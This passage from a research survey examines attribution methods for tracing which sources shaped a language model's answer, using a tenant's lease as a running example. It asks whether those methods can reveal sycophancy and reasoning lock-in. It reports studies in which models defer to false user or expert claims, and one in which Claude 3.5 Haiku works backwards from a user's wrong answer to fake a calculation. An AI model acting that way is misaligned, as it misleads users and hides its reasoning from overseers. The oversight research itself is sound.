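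Following only the strongest route can also miss most of the lease's influence. If one route carries 0.10 and nine others carry 0.05 each, the strongest accounts for less than a fifth of the 0.55 total.

Yuan and colleagues study models that reason about images. In one example, the evidence for the answer is an officer's cap, which influences the answer through words in the reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". The relevant piece of the image ranks 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the single strongest route, and 2nd when they add up all routes.

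Their method, VTRACE, uses nearly the same formula as CAGE:

$$R=\sum_{\tau\ge1}\gamma^\tau\widehat W^\tau=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I$$

$\widehat W$ contains the direct scores, and $\gamma$ sets how much each further step counts. VTRACE differs mainly in dividing all scores by the largest one instead of making each token's incoming scores add up to one. A token with many inputs can therefore pass on more than a token with few, and the results are rankings rather than shares.

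VTRACE measures the image's total contribution to the response by masking the image, the text and then both, and recording how far the response's log-probability falls each time. It then applies the two-player Shapley value, as the previous section did for the lease and the earlier answer. Measuring the totals separately from the graph seems sensible, because the graph's totals depend heavily on how the method scales its scores.

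On MMStar, a set of questions about images, VTRACE scored 0.352 and FlashTrace 0.394 in a deletion test that ranked only pieces of the image, where lower is better. The adjustment between image and text can't account for this difference, because it doesn't change the order of pieces within the image. The extra routes may not account for all of it either, because VTRACE also calculates its direct scores differently. The test scores the whole response, including its reasoning. It shows that the top-ranked pieces matter for the response, but not which route they take to the final answer.

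### Across turns and tool calls

The same problem occurs on a larger scale when a model works through many turns and calls tools. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's assistant that tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim goes back to turn 24, where the assistant combined the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 with an insurance entry in turn 9 and decided that the customer was eligible. The assistant had found that entry through a series of lookups that began with the user ID in turn 3.

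Tang and colleagues call this failure "provenance collapse". The original source gets a low score because the model had already incorporated the source's content into one of its own later turns, and the final answer drew on that turn.

Their remedy, Tokengeist, applies an ordinary attribution method again and again:

1. It scores every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, and gives each turn the score of its best sentence.
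2. It keeps the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If a turn comes from the user or the system prompt, the trace stops there.
4. If a turn is the result of a tool, the trace moves to the assistant's turn that called the tool.
5. If a turn comes from the assistant, Tokengeist attributes that whole turn to the text before it in the same way.

The trace can go up to eight steps deep. At each turn, Tokengeist discards every link that scores less than 85% of the strongest one. In the lease example, this would remove the direct link from the lease to the answer, which scores 0.2, because the link from the summary scores 0.8. The trace would still reach the lease through the summary. Tokengeist therefore identifies sources but does not divide credit among them.

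To test it, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, which contains 3,970 claims from 685 conversations with tool-using assistants. Each claim has a reference graph of the turns behind it, up to 17 steps deep. Their main measure, source recall, is the proportion of original sources that a method finds. With average attention as the base method, source recall rose from 11–38% to 82–94%, depending on the model and the set of conversations. The table gives averages over four models for the larger set, customer service conversations from the TauBench benchmark. The F1 scores measure how well the links between turns match the reference graph, with 100 as a perfect match.

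| Base method | Source recall, one pass | Source recall, traced | Links (F1), one pass | Links (F1), traced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attention | 15.4 | 86.9 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| AT2 | 19.9 | 86.2 | 18.1 | 54.5 |
| AttnTrace | 28.1 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Text similarity | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

The rule for tool results explains little of the gain in source recall. On its own, it added at most 4 points on these conversations.

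Text similarity compares only the meaning of sentences and uses no information from inside the model, yet with tracing it finds three quarters of the sources. High source recall is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what the model used. Attention does much better on the links, which suggests that it adds information about the route from the context to the answer.

The reference graphs also come from language models. Four models annotated the claims, and the final graph was usually one that at least two of them agreed on. Three of the researchers checked the first model's graphs for 100 claims and accepted 95%, and one researcher settled 52 difficult or borderline cases without knowing which model had produced which graph. No person drew a graph from scratch. The annotators worked from the transcript, so they could judge which turns supplied the information for a claim, but not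 which turns influenced the model. Tang and colleagues say the scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's "internal causal graph".

The model that wrote the text and the model that supplied the attribution differed even more for TauBench, where GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters supplied the attribution. Tang and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the turns and used the same model to trace the rewritten text. Tracing still raised source recall from 31.3% to 89.3%, though this test covered only the claims whose sources survived the rewriting.

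Source recall also depends on what counts as a source. A trace passes through tool results and ends at messages from the user or the system prompt. For the airline claim, a trace gets credit for finding the user ID in turn 3, but an overseer who doubts the claim would much rather see the insurance entry in turn 9. The link scores do take turn 9 into account.

With the default settings, Tokengeist keeps the best-scoring turns no matter how low their scores are. It would therefore trace the assistant's first answer, "30 days", to the tenant's question, even though the number came from training.

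### How long a prompt keeps its influence

A source could score low simply because it is many turns back. Tang and colleagues checked this on ConFETTI, their smaller set of conversations. Among sources at most four turns away, a single pass with average attention found 65.0% of those one step from the claim but only 29.9% of those two or three steps away. Distance in turns also mattered, since the pass found only 31.8% of one-step sources ten or more turns away.

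Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the effect of distance directly. The title refers to the idea in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Xiang took two prompts that differed slightly, such as one about rain in Paris and one about snow, and followed both with exactly the same passage by a human writer. At each position in the passage, he compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at every layer. As the words are identical, any difference must come from the prompts. For layer $l$ and position $t$ in the continuation $c$, the difference between prompts $x$ and $x'$ is

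$$\delta_l(t)=\lVert h_l(x'c,\,t)-h_l(xc,\,t)\rVert$$

The difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance, $t^{-\alpha}$. Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to a quarter. The size of the change in the prompt hardly affected the rate. The difference between two unrelated sentences shrank about as fast as the difference between two sentences that varied by one word.

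Information about the prompt can reach a later position along two paths, even though the continuation's words are fixed. On the direct path, the model attends to the prompt. On the relay path, it attends to words in the continuation whose hidden states already carry information from the prompt. In the trained Pythia-160m, the relay path made up about half of the remaining difference in the deeper layers. The two contributions partly cancelled each other there, so their separate sizes are hard to interpret.

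Attention to the model's own words can pick up information from the lease because of the relay path. Holding the words fixed doesn't remove this path, so direct influence includes it.

Xiang also proved a bound. In a model with $L$ layers and a prompt of $P$ tokens, if the attention scores are bounded and the hidden states don't come too close to zero, then

$$\delta_L(t)\le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

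The prompt's effect on the next token, given all the text so far, must eventually vanish at this rate. But the constant $C$ is so large in trained models that the bound doesn't limit the effect at the lengths Xiang measured (at most about 2,000 tokens). For the early layers of Pythia-160m, he estimates that the bound would start to limit it only when the continuation is more than ten million times as long as the prompt. Xiang measured the exponents of 0.55 to 0.7, and they don't follow from the theorem.

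The influence of a lease in the prompt may well fade more slowly than Xiang measured. Xiang's continuations were mostly Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompt, so the prompt did not help the model predict them. A lease would help an assistant predict what comes after the words "your lease requires". Xiang's models were also small, and most had no training as chat assistants.

In a smaller experiment, Xiang let the models write their own continuations. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could no longer tell from the text which details, wording or genre the prompt had contained. It could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time for one model and 84% for another, compared with 50% by guessing. Yet when the continuation was fixed, the trace of the prompt's language in Pythia's hidden states faded about as fast as that of a single changed word. Most likely, a French prompt makes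 the first words French, and each later word then follows French text. The experiment used only three scenes, but it is a clear example of a prompt having much more influence when the model writes the continuation than when the continuation is fixed.

### What tracing back loses

Suppose the lease requires 60 days' notice from the landlord and 30 from the tenant, and the assistant summarizes this as "Either side must give 60 days' notice." The summary comes from the lease but misstates it. Its traced share could still be 0.92, the same as for an accurate summary, because the calculation tracks influence without checking whether the summary agrees with the lease.

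Tang and colleagues found such errors in their conversations. In one, an assistant said an appointment lasted until 2:00 PM when the tool result gave 2:00 AM. A trace can lead an overseer to the tool result, where the mistake is obvious, but the overseer has to read it. On claims with errors, tracing raised the F1 score for locating the turns behind the error by 40 to 50 points compared with a single pass using average attention or AT2.

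Multiplying shares also assumes that whatever the answer took from the summary has the same origins as the summary as a whole. Suppose the summary covers both the deposit and the notice period. It draws 0.6 from the deposit clause, 0.3 from the notice clause and 0.1 from the tenant's question. The answer draws 0.2 directly from the notice clause and 0.8 from the summary, but uses only the part about notice. The traced shares are:

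| Source | Calculation | Traced share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposit clause | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Notice clause | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.44 |
| Tenant's question | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |

The deposit clause ranks highest even though it had nothing to do with the answer. Tracing smaller pieces of text would reduce this problem, because a method could then trace only the words "60 days". Tokengeist traces whole turns, partly because smaller pieces would make its graphs much larger and their scores harder to compare.

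A trace can also identify the cause correctly but omit the information an overseer most needs. In another of Tang and colleagues' conversations, a customer asked an assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then immediately told it to cancel only the hotel. The assistant cancelled the flight anyway. The reference graph leads back to the first request and leaves out the correction, because the correction did not cause the mistake. An overseer who read only the turns in that graph would see a clear instruction to cancel the flight and no sign that anything had gone wrong.

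## Whether the split can reveal sycophancy

If the assistant gives in to the tenant and answers 90, an attribution method should give the tenant's claim a high share. The strongest positive result so far comes from a method that divides the context and leaves out the model's own text.

### The Authority Share Index

In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave five open models multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a short biography of an invented expert and a sentence citing the expert in support of a wrong answer. Some prompts had two experts. Each prompt ended with "My answer is", and the researchers took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. They called an answer sycophantic if it matched the expert's and resistant if it was correct, and they excluded other wrong answers.

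The experiment used 285 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and paired each question with each of its three wrong options. Running each pair in six text arrangements on five models of about 8 billion parameters gave 25,650 prompts.

For each answer, they used Integrated Gradients to score how much every token contributed to the logit of the chosen letter. The Authority Share Index (ASI) is the expert's part of the positive scores:

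$$\mathrm{ASI}=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{expert}}\max(0,A_t)}{\sum_{t\in\text{expert}}\max(0,A_t)+\sum_{t\in\text{question}}\max(0,A_t)}$$

$A_t$ is the score of token $t$, and the question includes its answer options. An index of 0.5 means the expert's text and the question contributed equally. Framing text such as "My answer is" doesn't count.

The average index was higher for sycophantic answers than for resistant ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. Its size varied a lot between models:

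| Model | Significant arrangements | Largest effect size ($d$) | Approximate AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 6 of 6 | 1.74 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 1.09 | 78 |
| Llama-3.0-8B | 6 of 6 | 0.71 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 of 6 | 0.47 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 6 | 0.40 | 61 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The last column converts it to the scale used for the Lookback Lens, assuming both groups are normally distributed with equal spread. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the false claim in 77% to 91% of cases, depending on the arrangement. Even in the arrangement where the index worked best, it would do little better than chance at identifying those answers.

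Part of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. Suppose the expert says the answer is C. If the model answers C, the index explains the logit of C, and the expert's sentence supports that answer. If the model answers B, the index explains the logit of B, and the same sentence gets mostly negative scores, which the formula drops. The expert's share would therefore tend to be higher whenever the model's answer matches the expert's, whatever the reason. Explaining the logit of the same letter in both cases would be fairer.

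Nguyen and colleagues also tried an index based on net scores. It gave a significant difference in 31 of 75 comparisons, compared with 57 for the positive-only version. They chose the positive-only version partly because of this result, so some of its advantage may not carry over to new data.

A larger problem is that every claim in the experiment was false. A model that accepts a correct claim from an expert would presumably have a high index too, so we can't tell from this result whether the index can separate sycophancy from sensible trust. The researchers also didn't restrict the comparison to questions that the model could answer without the expert. When a model can't answer a question itself, it is reasonable for it to rely on a distinguished professor, even if the professor turns out to be wrong.

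In four of the five models, the claim in the expert's text made up a larger part of the expert's share in sycophantic answers than in resistant ones, and the biography made up a smaller part. All 15 invented experts had impressive credentials, so the experiment had no undistinguished source to compare them with and can't show that credentials don't matter.

The researchers then tried to use the scores to reduce sycophancy. They blanked out the five highest-scoring tokens in sycophantic prompts, measured how the model's internal state changed, and used the average difference to steer the model. In the most successful case, sycophantic answers fell from 96% to 25%. A model that picked letters at random would also match the expert 25% of the time, so this drop is weaker causal evidence for the scores than it looks. In their best arrangements, four of the five models ended up at 24% or 25%. A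 model that got 65% of the questions right and whose answers didn't depend on the expert would match the false claim 12% of the time. The steering may therefore have damaged the models' ability to answer at all, and the sycophancy rate alone can't rule this out.

The index has no self share because the researchers supplied the words "My answer is" and the model wrote only one letter, which left no earlier output to score. In the tenant's conversation, the index could compare the tenant's claim with the lease when the assistant writes "90", but it would leave out the assistant's earlier answer and any reasoning.

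### When a claim should change the answer

Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. A source now endorses one of the wrong options. The source is right with probability $p$, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the endorsed option should become

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p+0.3\,(1-p)}$$

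If the source is right 90% of the time, the claim has a 0.75 probability of being true given what the model knows, and the model should switch to the wrong answer. At 50%, the probability is 0.25, and the model should keep its answer. At 20%, it is 0.08, slightly less than before the source made the claim. The claim is false in all three cases. In the 90% case, a good attribution method would assign a large share of the answer to the claim, even though the model did nothing wrong by switching.

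Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging how models update, without assuming that models follow it. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied whether the endorsement came from the user, a friend of the user, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

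The models followed false claims from credible sources far more often than false claims from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The user still had some influence, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from the user's friend.

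Models might still agree with users to please them. To check this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The researchers also used a separate task, in which the best choice depended on who received the response, to check that the models could take the recipient into account. So models seem to treat the user mainly as a source of information, at least on factual questions.

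Apparent support doesn't explain everything, though. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reason about images, and varied the wording of a user's wrong answer. On average, the models followed the wrong answer 58% of the time when the user simply wrote "The answer is" before it, 45% when the user claimed to be an expert, and only 24% when the user wrote "I am absolutely convinced". The bare statement still worked more often than the claim of expertise when the researchers averaged over several paraphrases. A bare statement offers no support, so models that weighed only the evidence should not have followed it most often. Models may treat the bare statement as part of the question, and "I am absolutely convinced" as a sign that the claim is somebody's opinion.

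Resistance to the user can be misleading too. Shapira and colleagues ran another comparison in which half the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. The figures are the percentage of suggestions each model adopted:

| Model | From the user | From a trustworthy source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but even if every suggestion it accepted from trustworthy sources was correct, it rejected nearly half of their correct suggestions. Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem, since it must have accepted at least 96% of the trustworthy sources' wrong suggestions and more than half of the user's wrong ones. System prompts that warned only about agreeing with users also made models less likely to follow other sources. A model could therefore have a low share on the user's claim because it judges evidence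 well or because it rarely changes its answer.

### Pressure and evidence

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, propose a definition with two parts, which separates these cases. Let $Q$ be a question, $C$ and $C'$ two documents that support opposite answers, and $P$ a message that pushes for an answer without giving evidence. A model is pressure-independent if the message makes no difference to its response:

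$$\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)=\pi(\cdot\mid C,Q)$$

It is evidence-responsive if changing the document does make a difference, even under pressure:

$$\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)\ne\pi(\cdot\mid P,C',Q)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over responses. In practice, the researchers replace exact equality with thresholds on how far two responses differ in meaning. For the lease, an overseer could run three conversations and compare the answers:

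| Behaviour | Lease says 60, no claim | Lease says 60, tenant insists on 90 | Lease says 45, tenant insists on 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the lease | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Follows the tenant | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Repeats a default | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The model that repeats its default is unaffected by pressure but doesn't respond to evidence. Mohsin and colleagues count either yielding to pressure or ignoring evidence as sycophancy. It seems clearer to say that the model ignored evidence, since the tenant had no influence on its default.

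The definition depends on deciding in advance which messages are pressure. Mohsin and colleagues sensibly count a doctor's explanation of how a drug works as evidence and a doctor's demand for agreement as pressure. But they also count "As an expert, I believe" as pressure, although by Bayes' rule an expert's opinion should usually get some weight. A model that gave it none would be pressure-independent but would be wrong to ignore the opinion. The definition works well enough for the tenant's "I'm sure it's 90", which conflicts with a written clause.

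Training a model to resist pressure may make it stop responding to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models. They counted how often the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user suggested another answer and asked "Are you sure?", and how often they corrected a wrong answer after receiving a note with good evidence. They then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure.

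Across four sets of questions, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12, at least one of two measures of updating got worse. For Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking task, yielding fell by 33 percentage points and correct updating from the notes fell by 54. Some of the other losses were only a point or two. Training on both goals improved both in 9 of the 16 cases, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Mohsin and colleagues also report gains on both after training with separate rewards for resisting pressure and following the document, but they scored the results with the same kind of language classifier that supplied the rewards.

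The two behaviours seem to share parts of the network. Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contributed to each behaviour on one set of questions, and between 32 and 45 of the top 50 were the same. Shapira and colleagues took a more direct approach. They set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero, out of billions, and measured how far various claims still moved the log-odds of an answer:

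| Model | User's false claim, before | User's false claim, after | Reliable source's correct claim, before | Reliable source's correct claim, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, useful updating fell by more than half and sycophancy by about a third. In Qwen, sycophancy fell more. General abilities changed little in either model, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation. If the same components carry a user's bare assertion and a textbook's correction, the path from claim to answer may look much the same in both cases, and finding that path inside the model would not be enough to identify sycophancy.

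Ma and colleagues also presented the same evidence either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. All four models corrected fewer mistakes on average when it was presented as the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B's correction rate dropped from 54% to 40%. So a model can give too little weight to good evidence from a user, as well as too much weight to a user's bare assertion.

### Sycophancy that travels through the reasoning

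So far, the claim has influenced the answer with little or no reasoning in between. Suppose instead that the assistant first writes, "The tenant may have a newer version of the lease, so 90 days probably applies," and then concludes, "So the answer is 90." An attribution method that scores all earlier text would probably give most of the credit for "90" to the assistant's own sentence. The self share would be high and the tenant's share low. Under the hypothesis, this pattern indicates lock-in.

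In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. The prompt said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

The researchers drew an attribution graph, which traces how features inside a model influence one another and the next token. The graph linked the model's 0.8 to the user's 4 and to the coming multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a cosine that would produce it. Someone who attributed only the final 4 might see an ordinary calculation, because the 4 does follow from 5 × 0.8, and miss the sycophancy one step earlier. This is a single example, and the graph describes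 a simplified replacement for the model rather than the model itself, but it shows the mechanism unusually clearly.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences where this kind of agreement takes hold. The study used science questions that each model could usually answer, and placed them at the end of a conversation in which the user shared something personal and then suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence $s_k$ in the reasoning, the model continued 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

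$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k)=\mathrm{acc}(s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})-\mathrm{acc}(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if accuracy drops by at least 50 percentage points once the sentence is included, and a correct anchor if accuracy rises by at least that much.

In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about tectonic plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, by about 220 to 1. Its fifth sentence mentioned the village and leaned towards tidal waves, and after that the model favoured the user's answer by about 11 to 1.

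For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic reasoning traces contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Duszenko concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on a few crucial sentences, while correct reasoning draws support from many. The model's starting accuracy may explain much of the difference. The model usually knew the answer, so its accuracy probably started high in most conversations, leaving plenty of room for a 50-point fall but little for a 50-point rise.

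The study found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 conversations, only 101 of which ended in the wrong answer. If all the anchors came from those 101, they averaged more than 14 per conversation. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points that many times unless it keeps recovering in between, so a single anchor may not commit the model to an answer.

The anchors tended to come early, most often 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. In all four models Duszenko tested, a classifier could predict the type of anchor better from the model's internal state at the anchor (73% to 78%) than from its state at the end of the prompt (55% to 68%). This suggests that sycophancy builds up as the model writes. The prompt is still a cause, since the user's suggestion started the process. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how far this applies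 to longer, open-ended answers.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the user's claim influences the answer through the model's reasoning. In cases where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, they left the image and the user's wrong claim in place but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written when the claim was absent. The model then wrote only a final answer. In terms of mediation analysis, this keeps the direct route from the claim to the answer and removes the route through the reasoning.

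| Model | Maths problems: answers recovered | Pathology images: answers recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 50% of 50 | 22% of 50 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 96% of 45 | 0% of 5 |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 94% of 49 | 45% of 47 |
| All three | 79% of 144 | 31% of 102 |

On the maths problems, most of the influence seems to have passed through the reasoning. On yes/no questions about pathology images, the user's claim could usually overturn the answer even with the correct reasoning in place. In the maths problems, the model could simply have copied the answer from the reasoning, since a correct derivation normally ends with it. Even so, the reasoning text could outweigh the user's claim. The experiment covered only the most stubborn cases, so the percentages don't describe sycophantic answers in general.

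The shares would probably differ between the two tasks. A sycophantic maths answer might have a high self share, while a sycophantic pathology answer might have a high share on the user's claim, although the user caused both. Tracing the model's own sentences back to their sources, as CAGE and Tokengeist do, could help with the maths answers. But the trace would also lead back to the tenant's message if the tenant had pasted a signed amendment and the assistant had reasoned from it correctly.

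### The same claim with different support

To tell the two apart, an overseer has to keep the claim the same and vary what stands behind it. Shapira and colleagues provide most of the design. In the lease example, the overseer would run the conversation several times, each time with a different reason to believe that the notice period is 90 days. The table gives invented probabilities that three assistants answer 90:

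| The tenant's message | Weighs the support | Yields to assertion | Rarely updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No claim | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "My neighbour thinks it's 90." | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| "I'm sure it's 90." | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| "A housing lawyer read the lease and says it's 90." | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| A signed amendment that says 90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

An ordinary sycophancy test uses only the rows for no claim and for "I'm sure it's 90". The assistant that rarely updates would score best of the three on that test, even though it usually ignores a signed amendment.

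The shifts are easier to compare in log-odds. For the assistant that yields to assertion, "I'm sure it's 90" raises the log-odds of 90 by 5.98 and the amendment raises them by 7.54, so the bare assertion has 79% of the amendment's effect. This ratio is 15% for the assistant that weighs the support and zero for the one that rarely updates. However, the amendment raises the log-odds by only 2.40 for the assistant that rarely updates, so the overseer needs the ratio to detect sycophancy and the effect of good evidence to detect stubbornness.

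The neighbour's row helps identify the cause. If the neighbour's opinion has almost as much influence as the tenant's, the assistant is probably too trusting in general. If only the tenant's opinion has a large effect, the assistant defers to the user in particular. The test also needs cases where the claim is true and the assistant's first answer is wrong, because otherwise an assistant could score well by never changing its answer.

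The assistant should write a whole new reply for each version, because rescoring the original reply would miss any effect the claim has on the answer through the reasoning. This indirect effect was probably most of the claim's effect in the maths experiment by Islam and colleagues.

Attribution could then help explain a bad result. If "I'm sure it's 90" has nearly the same effect as the amendment, the claim's share and a trace through the reasoning might identify the sentence where the assistant gave in. The overseer should be careful about comparing shares between versions, because an amendment contains many more words than a bare assertion and replaces some of the other text among which the attribution is divided. The change in the probability of 90 doesn't have this problem.

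## Whether the split can reveal reasoning lock-in

Suppose the tenant pastes the lease and the assistant still answers 30. The hypothesis predicts a high self share, but an assistant can repeat itself for different reasons. It may have settled on the answer early in its reasoning, it may be keeping the answer despite later evidence, or it may give more weight to a number that appears in its own turn. Only keeping the answer despite later evidence is lock-in. Settling early does no harm if nothing relevant arrives afterwards, and a model can favour its own text even without new evidence.

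### Answers that settle early

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when a model's answer stops changing. They took the written reasoning of three open models on maths, logic and science questions, cut it off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

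$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually settled the answer. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the type of question. For a Gemma 4 model from Google, it often came 13% to 23% of the way through. Before the boundary, models sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later revised it, so a confident early answer is not necessarily final.

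Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems, by at most 5 each, and made it answer again. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same:

| Numbers changed | Up to the boundary | After the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they changed the later numbers, they left the correct earlier reasoning in place. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that reasoning after the boundary has little or no influence. They warn against treating this later reasoning as useless, since it might help the model judge its own confidence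 or prepare for later turns.

None of this is lock-in, because no new evidence arrives while the model is reasoning. A model that has solved a problem halfway through should keep the same answer from then on. Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so most of the stable answers they followed were presumably right. The self share would probably be high after the boundary whether the answer was right or wrong, because the model's own text contains the calculation that settled it.

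*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* proposes a way in which settling early could do harm. In its Hypothesis Lock-In Model, a language model picks a first hypothesis $h_0$ for a question $q$ and then writes each piece of reasoning $R_t$ under the influence of that hypothesis:

$$h_0\sim P(\cdot\mid q),\qquad R_t\sim P(\cdot\mid q,\,h_0,\,R_{<t})$$

Reasoning that agrees with the first hypothesis, $h_0$, makes further agreement more likely, so the language model's stated confidence grows as it writes, but whether its answer is right still depends on $h_0$. This stylised model assumes that reasoning never corrects $h_0$, and an experiment on lock-in would have to test that assumption.

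The paper's own evidence is thin because it tested only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 47 trick questions, and only 42% of all responses were usable. Accuracy was 46% without reasoning, 73% with a little, 65% with a medium amount and 74% with the most. The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 49 percentage points to about 25. So the longest reasoning seems to have corrected many first answers, although the model was still overconfident.

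The paper's main claim rests on unreliable calibration errors. Calibration error is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. The paper reports errors of 0.044 and 0.015, but the overall gaps are 0.49 and 0.25.

### Evidence that arrives after an answer

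A test for lock-in has to supply evidence after the model has begun to answer. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Evidence, Different Answers* by splitting up maths problems. The user asks the question first, then supplies the facts one message at a time, and the model replies to each message. By the last message, the model has all the information. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the problems when it got each one whole, 87.4% when it got the pieces together in one message, and 65.9% when it got them over several turns. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower multi-turn score to what they call self-anchored drift, in which guesses from the model's early replies pull the final answer away from the evidence.

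Their Self-Anchor Attention Ratio (SAAR) compares attention to two groups of tokens while the model writes its final answer. One group contains the relevant facts from the user, and the other contains guesses and conclusions from the assistant's earlier replies:

$$\mathrm{SAAR}=\log\frac{\bar A(\text{user evidence})}{\bar A(\text{earlier commitments})}$$

$\bar A$ is the average attention per token, calculated for each layer over all its heads. The full formula adds a small constant to both averages. The SAAR suits this problem better than the lookback ratio because the lookback ratio would count the assistant's earlier turns as context. The SAAR also leaves out attention sinks and irrelevant text, but someone must first mark the two groups of tokens.

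Lin and colleagues report the SAAR for four versions of Qwen3-8B on the split-up problems. Two versions used a prompt that made the model write a short check or summary before each reply. They trained the last version to match the predictions of an unchanged copy of the model that saw the whole problem at once. The final column gives the SAAR converted back to an ordinary ratio.

| Version | Correct answers | SAAR | Attention per token, evidence ÷ commitments |
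| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 65.9% | 1.45 | 4.3 |
| Checks whether the information is complete | 67.0% | 1.64 | 5.2 |
| Restates the current goal | 72.8% | 1.83 | 6.2 |
| Trained | 82.5% | 2.49 | 12.1 |

SAAR rises with accuracy across the four versions, but these are averages and don't show whether a low SAAR could identify an individual wrong answer. No SAAR value is an obvious warning level either, since the unchanged model gave each token of evidence over four times as much attention as each token of its earlier commitments and still got a third of the problems wrong.

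Lin and colleagues use SAAR to describe attention, "not as a causal explanation of model reasoning". They also write that in their data the evidence group "jointly reflects evidence relevance and speaker role", because all the evidence came from the user and all the commitments came from the assistant. A model could therefore get a high SAAR by favouring whatever the user writes. In the tenant's conversation, such a model might drop its 30 and accept the tenant's 90.

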